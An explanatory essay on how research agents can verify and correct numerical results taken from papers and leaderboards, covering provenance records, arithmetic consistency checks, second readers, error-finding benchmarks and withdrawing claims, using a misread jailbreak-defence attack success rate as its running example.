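Four documents now contain the 4.8% figure, and all of them got it from one misread cell. The later agent's own defence, with a rate of 20%, looks far worse than the baseline when it is actually far better. Unlike the first entry, the new one can be checked against a published paper that contains exactly that number. If the first site keeps only the best result for each method, the 4.8% will replace the corrected figure.

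## Which checks keep a misread result out of later work?

An agent can probably keep most misread results out of later work by opening the paper and reading the table cell where the result should be. An agent that had done this for the 4.8% jailbreak figure would have found 48.0%. But this check can't show whether the paper is right, and it can fail if software has garbled the table. Those problems need other checks, some of which take hours.

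### From the listing to the cell

The steps below are for checking a decisive claim. Researchers have documented the errors they target, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on research agents.

1. Use the site to find the paper, and treat the listed number only as a lead.
2. Open the right version of the paper and note which one it is.
3. Find the cell by looking for the method and the benchmark, not for the number.
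4. Read the row and column labels, the caption and any footnotes.
5. Write down the unit, whether higher or lower is better, which part of the data the authors tested on, and any other conditions.
6. Compare the cell with what the abstract and main text say about the same result.
7. Save all of this in a provenance record, a note that stays with the claim.
8. Mark anything that remains unchecked, and keep the mark when the claim goes into a report.

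The final published version of a paper is usually best for a score, but it isn't always best for finding the code. For example, the abstract that Timmer and colleagues published in the conference proceedings links to the MetaLead data in an anonymous peer-review repository, and such links can expire. The preprint links to an ordinary GitHub repository. An agent that tried only the published link might wrongly record that the code had disappeared.

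Searching the paper for the number in step 3 is risky because the number may appear there with a different meaning. HyperAI, for example, swapped precision and recall for TDMS-IE. An agent that starts from the labels instead has to work out what the number measures.

Researchers who use language models already do some of these checks by hand. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight of them about how they write literature reviews. One described pasting titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar, which shows that a paper exists but not that it contains the claimed result. The participants also compared the models' output with the original PDFs, and found this slow. One valued NotebookLM, Google's research tool, because it links its text to the relevant place in the paper. A provenance record adds the same kind of link to an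 agent's notes, so the next reader doesn't have to search the paper again.

The record below is for a result from *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models could find serious errors planted in research papers. A digest might shorten the result to "GPT-5 finds 39% of errors in papers".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-5 found 39.1% of planted errors when it could list ten suspect passages |
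| Source and version | Xi and colleagues, *FLAWS*, preprint of November 2025 |
| Place in the paper | Introduction, table ranking five models, row "GPT 5", accuracy column for k = 10 |
| Unit and direction | Percentage of paper–error pairs; higher is better |
| Data | 713 pairs, made from papers accepted at ICML 2025 |
| Conditions | Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 planted the errors; with only three passages, GPT-5 found 19.2% |
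| Comparison with the text | The abstract and introduction also give 39.1% for k = 10 |
| Arithmetic | 279 out of 713 is 39.1% |
| Reader | A language model, using text converted from the PDF |
| Not checked | The table as it looks in the PDF; GPT-5's results on the errors it planted itself |
| Used in | Notes on error-finding models |

Several of these entries prevent specific mistakes. Without the conditions, a reader could mistake 39.1% for the share of ordinary mistakes that GPT-5 finds in ordinary papers. The data entry specifies "pairs" because an agent that copied the number correctly but wrote "713 papers" would be wrong. Xi and colleagues downloaded only 623 papers, so at least 90 of them must appear twice, with a different planted error each time.

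If an agent has seen only a leaderboard entry, it should record the leaderboard as the source and include the number itself in the "not checked" field. In its report, it should say that the site lists the score, without attributing the score to the paper.

### Arithmetic checks

Some errors are visible without the original paper because the numbers can't all be right. In a converted copy of the MetaLead paper, Timmer and colleagues' table of complete result tuples gives AxCell a precision of 14.45%, a recall of 79.69% and an F1 of 76.37%. With precision P and recall R, the formula for F1 is:

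F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This can never exceed the ordinary average of P and R, which here is about 47%, so 76.37% is impossible. There is also a tighter limit. For a given precision, F1 is highest when recall is perfect, and setting R to 1 gives:

F1 ≤ 2P / (1 + P) = 0.289 / 1.1445 = 25.3%

MetaLead's figures are averages over papers, but averaging doesn't raise the limit on F1. The limit rises more slowly as precision increases, so the average limit is lower when precision varies between papers than when every paper has the average precision. For example, if one paper has a precision of 0% and another has 28.9%, their average precision is 14.45%. Their F1 limits are 0% and 44.8%, which average 22.4%.

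AxCell could process only 36 of the 43 papers, but the missing seven can't explain the reported F1 either. Even if Timmer and colleagues had counted those seven as zeros for precision and left them out of F1, precision on the other 36 would be 17.3% and F1 could be at most 29.4%.

The recall and F1 probably belong to another row. The paper's table for individual fields lists the same recall and F1, 79.69% and 76.37%, for AxCell's identification of the task, with a precision of 78.06%, which is consistent with them.

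The converted text doesn't show whether the mistake is in the paper or came from the conversion. The conversion clearly introduced some errors, such as "Daseilles" for "Baselines". But conversion software usually misreads individual characters and would rarely copy two numbers exactly from another table, so a mistake in the paper seems more likely. If the published PDF has the same two numbers in that row, the conversion didn't cause the mistake. Until someone checks the PDF, an agent should leave the recall and F1 out of its work and mark the precision as unconfirmed.

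Leaderboard software that sorted the rows by F1 would put AxCell, a system from 2020, far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 48.89%. Even with the correct numbers, the comparison would be unfair because, according to a footnote, AxCell had to get only four fields right while the other systems had to get six.

Adding up a table's rows can reveal subtler problems. Timmer and colleagues also report how often each system confused baselines, proposed methods and variations. Each row of these tables should add up to 100%, and they write that they excluded papers with no results of the relevant type. But for the method they adapted from Şahinuç and colleagues, the rows add up to 81.82%, 77.27% and 63.64%, which are 18/22, 17/22 and 14/22. The table covers 22 papers, so the averages seem to count papers with no relevant results as zeros. Excluding those papers raises the share of variations that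 the method labelled correctly from 53% to 84%.

When two statements in a paper contradict each other, Puljak advises people who write research reviews to look for other reports of the same information, contact the authors and report the discrepancy openly. An agent can do the same, but the authors may take weeks to reply or not reply at all.

A program can run these arithmetic checks on every row of a table in seconds. But they catch only impossible combinations, so they can miss an attack success rate of 48.0% misread as 4.8%, since both values are possible.

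### A second reader

Medical researchers have long tested whether a second reader reduces copying errors. In a systematic review, which combines the results of many studies, researchers copy numbers from each study into a table, much as leaderboard software does. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only six studies of how often copying errors occur or what reduces them.

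The "up to 50%" figure for extraction errors in their abstract is the share of reviews with at least one error, not the share of wrong numbers. In a study by Horton and others, people who extracted data alone made errors in a median of 24–28% of items, with little difference between beginners and experts. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant*, a trial protocol, cites a similar rate of about 30% and reports that numerical results had the most errors in its authors' pilot data.

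Choosing the wrong number seems to be a bigger problem than miscopying the right one. Mathes and colleagues describe a comparison of three reviews that covered the same eight studies. Measured against one of the reviews, the other two had inaccurate values in 8–17% of cases and selected different data in 8–42%. Some of those differences may have been reasonable choices, since the researchers used their own review as the reference. In SciLead's analysis of the papers GPT-4 Turbo handled worst, most errors also came from using the wrong experiment in the paper.

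Mathes and colleagues found only one direct comparison of methods, by Buscemi and others. Two people who read 30 trials independently made fewer errors than one person whose work a second person checked, but independent reading took 49 minutes longer on average. The results of the six meta-analyses (which pool results from several trials) barely differed between the two methods. Pooling can reduce the effect of a mistake in one trial, but an agent that uses a single number as its baseline doesn't have that protection.

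The size of the benefit is easy to misread. Mathes and colleagues call it a "risk difference" of 21.7% in their text, but define it as a relative difference in the key to their table. If two independent readers get 15% of items wrong, a relative difference of 21.7% means that the other method gets about 18% wrong, whereas a risk difference of 21.7 percentage points would mean about 37%. They also report a p-value of 0.308 for inaccuracy in the text, but for omissions in the table. One of the reviewers extracted the data and another verified it, which is the method that did worse in Buscemi's comparison.

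An error can also change how certain a result looks. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* describes a meta-analysis that swapped the hospital admissions of one trial's treatment and control groups. The swap changed the pooled risk ratio only from 0.78 to 0.73, but it reduced the measured inconsistency between trials from 46% to zero, so the trials seemed to agree much better than they did. The meta-analysis did not report using a second extractor.

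The main lesson for agents is that the second reader should read the table cell before seeing the first reader's answer. Mathes and colleagues quote guidance from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, that at least two people should independently extract "quantitative and other critical data". An agent could likewise reserve a second reading for decisive claims.

Researchers have recently tried using a model as one of the readers. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a person checked data extracted by versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024, while other people did the usual extraction without AI. The two methods agreed on 77.2% of 9,341 items from 63 studies. Either method could be wrong on the roughly 2,100 others, so those are the items someone should check again.

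Newer results are better, at least for the values that models extract. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports accuracy of 98–100% over 51,352 data points in a two-year programme, but completeness of only 85–98%, so checking only the extracted values would miss most of the remaining problems. Bianchi and Vogt (2025) tested Elicit, an AI research assistant, and concluded that people should verify its output, and that fields such as the effect of a treatment are most likely to need a human reader.

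The human check takes most of the time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 26.6 seconds per study, but the whole process, including human review, took almost 14 minutes. That was still 22 minutes faster than extraction by hand.

### Two runs of one model

Comparing answers from two different models can also catch misread results. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models extracted data with about 80% accuracy. When GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer, it was right 94% of the time, but that figure excludes the items on which they disagreed.

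Running the same model twice is a weaker check because it may make the same mistake both times. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* ran one system ten times and measured reliability as the highest share of identical answers. A model that copied the development score instead of the test score in all ten runs would get 100% on this measure.

Repeated runs do catch some random slips. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested whether models could find known errors in published papers. OpenAI's o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. If it had found exactly the same errors every time, four runs would still have found only 18.4%. If every run had had an independent 18.4% chance of finding each error, four runs would have found

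1 − (1 − 0.184)⁴ = 55.7%

The actual result is about halfway between these extremes. Some errors were evidently harder for o3 than others, so extra runs helped less than independent readers of the same ability would have. Copying from a table is easier, but the same model can still repeatedly misread hard cases, such as an ambiguous column heading.

Different models can make the same mistake, especially when they read the same damaged text. If converting a PDF to text drops a dash or a decimal point, every model that reads the text may report the same wrong number. A better second check would have a different model read an image of the PDF page instead of the converted text.

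### Errors in the paper itself

Checking a claim against a known table cell is much easier than finding an error that nobody has pointed out. To check the claim, an agent needs one table and its surrounding text. To find an unknown error, it may have to follow a proof, notice that an experiment lacks a control, or compare figures many pages apart. Low scores on finding unknown errors therefore don't mean that models are bad at checking a leaderboard entry.

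Son and colleagues' benchmark, SPOT, was an early test of the harder task. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. More than a third were faults in equations or proofs, and 18 were conflicts between the values in a paper's text, tables and figures. The best model, o3, had a recall of 21.1% and precision of 6.1%.

The precision measured for o3 is probably too low because Son and colleagues counted every error it reported that wasn't on their list as false. They thought real but unlisted errors were very unlikely, but in a study by Bianchi and colleagues, reviewers found that 83% of the reported errors they checked were real. The two studies used different papers and models, so this doesn't give a corrected figure for o3, but it shows that published papers can contain many unlisted errors.

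Damaged text also caused false alarms in Son and colleagues' early trials, where models mistook faults in converted equations for errors in the papers. The researchers had another model correct the text using images of the pages, then checked every page by hand. An agent that finds an apparent error in a converted paper should look at the original page before reporting it.

*FLAWS* is a newer and larger test. Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages of ICML papers so that a key claim no longer held. The researchers then removed trivial or superficial changes. Each tested model listed the passages most likely to contain the error.

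| Model | Error among its top three passages | Error among its top ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

In 61% of cases, none of GPT-5's ten passages contained the planted error. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 60% of the planted errors in their own, much smaller test, but the two results aren't directly comparable because those errors may have been easier to spot. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones probably find more errors.

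Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and Shah in which models struggled to find errors deliberately placed in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when told to look for errors. An agent that needs to rely on a paper should therefore request a search for errors in the experiment it plans to use. Even if the search finds none, the result may still be wrong.

### Recomputing and rerunning

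If researchers have published a model's individual answers, an agent can recalculate the score from those answers without running the method again. Kardas and colleagues did this for TDMS-IE. Recalculating would also be the best way to replace the impossible AxCell row in MetaLead, if the system's predictions are available.

The agent has to run the code when it needs to know how the method performs and has no saved answers to score. This includes decisive comparisons in which the published scores come from different data or test conditions. For the jailbreak defence, reading the table cell can confirm that the paper reports 48.0%, but not how well the defence would do against the agent's own set of attacks. The agent should also read the evaluation script, because a faulty script can reproduce a meaningless published number.

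The table shows what each check might cost for a single result. The times are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Check | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the number with its cell | 2 minutes | Conditions given elsewhere, and errors in the paper |
| Reading the caption, footnotes and test setup | 10–30 minutes | Conditions the authors never mentioned |
| Arithmetic | Seconds | Wrong numbers that are still possible |
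| A second independent reading | As long as the first | Mistakes that both readers make |
| Searching the paper for unknown errors | Minutes, plus time to review each suspect passage | Often more than half of serious errors, judging by *FLAWS* |
| Recalculating a score from saved answers | Minutes to hours | Faults in the answers or the test data |
| Rerunning the code | Hours to weeks | Faults in the code that produce the same wrong score again |

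### Withdrawing a claim

Correcting a source doesn't correct the work that already relies on it, so an agent has to find every place where it used the old result. It can do this with the "used in" field of the provenance record. Searching for the number isn't enough, since "4.8%" may have become "under 5%" or "the strongest defence so far".

Suppose the first leaderboard site corrects the jailbreak defence's attack success rate from 4.8% to 48.0%. The agent should reopen the paper to see which number is right, because the correction can also be wrong. It should then mark the old claim as withdrawn and record the new value, the reason and the date. It should not delete the old claim, because a later agent that found 4.8% on the second site would not know the number had already been rejected and might add it again.

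The agent must also withdraw any conclusions it drew from the number. Its own defence, at 20%, now beats the baseline, so the ranking in its report is backwards. If it stopped developing the defence because of the 4.8%, it should reconsider.

If the report is already public, the agent or its operator should publish a corrected version with a note that gives both values and explains why the old one was wrong. Readers need this note because some copies of the old value will be impossible to find. The agent or operator should also tell any site known to have copied the result, as well as the second leaderboard site, which would otherwise still appear to be an independent source for 4.8%.

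The cause of the error determines what else needs checking. If the site misread one cell, its other entries from the same table are suspect. If a conversion lost a decimal point or a minus sign, the agent should recheck every number it took from that copy of the paper. If the authors changed the result in a new version, the agent should compare the versions, because they may have changed other results or the test conditions.

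Agents won't always hear about corrections, so before publishing, an agent should reopen the primary source for each decisive claim and compare its version with the one in the provenance record. If the version has changed, the agent can use the record to find which cell to read again. Otherwise, the check takes seconds.
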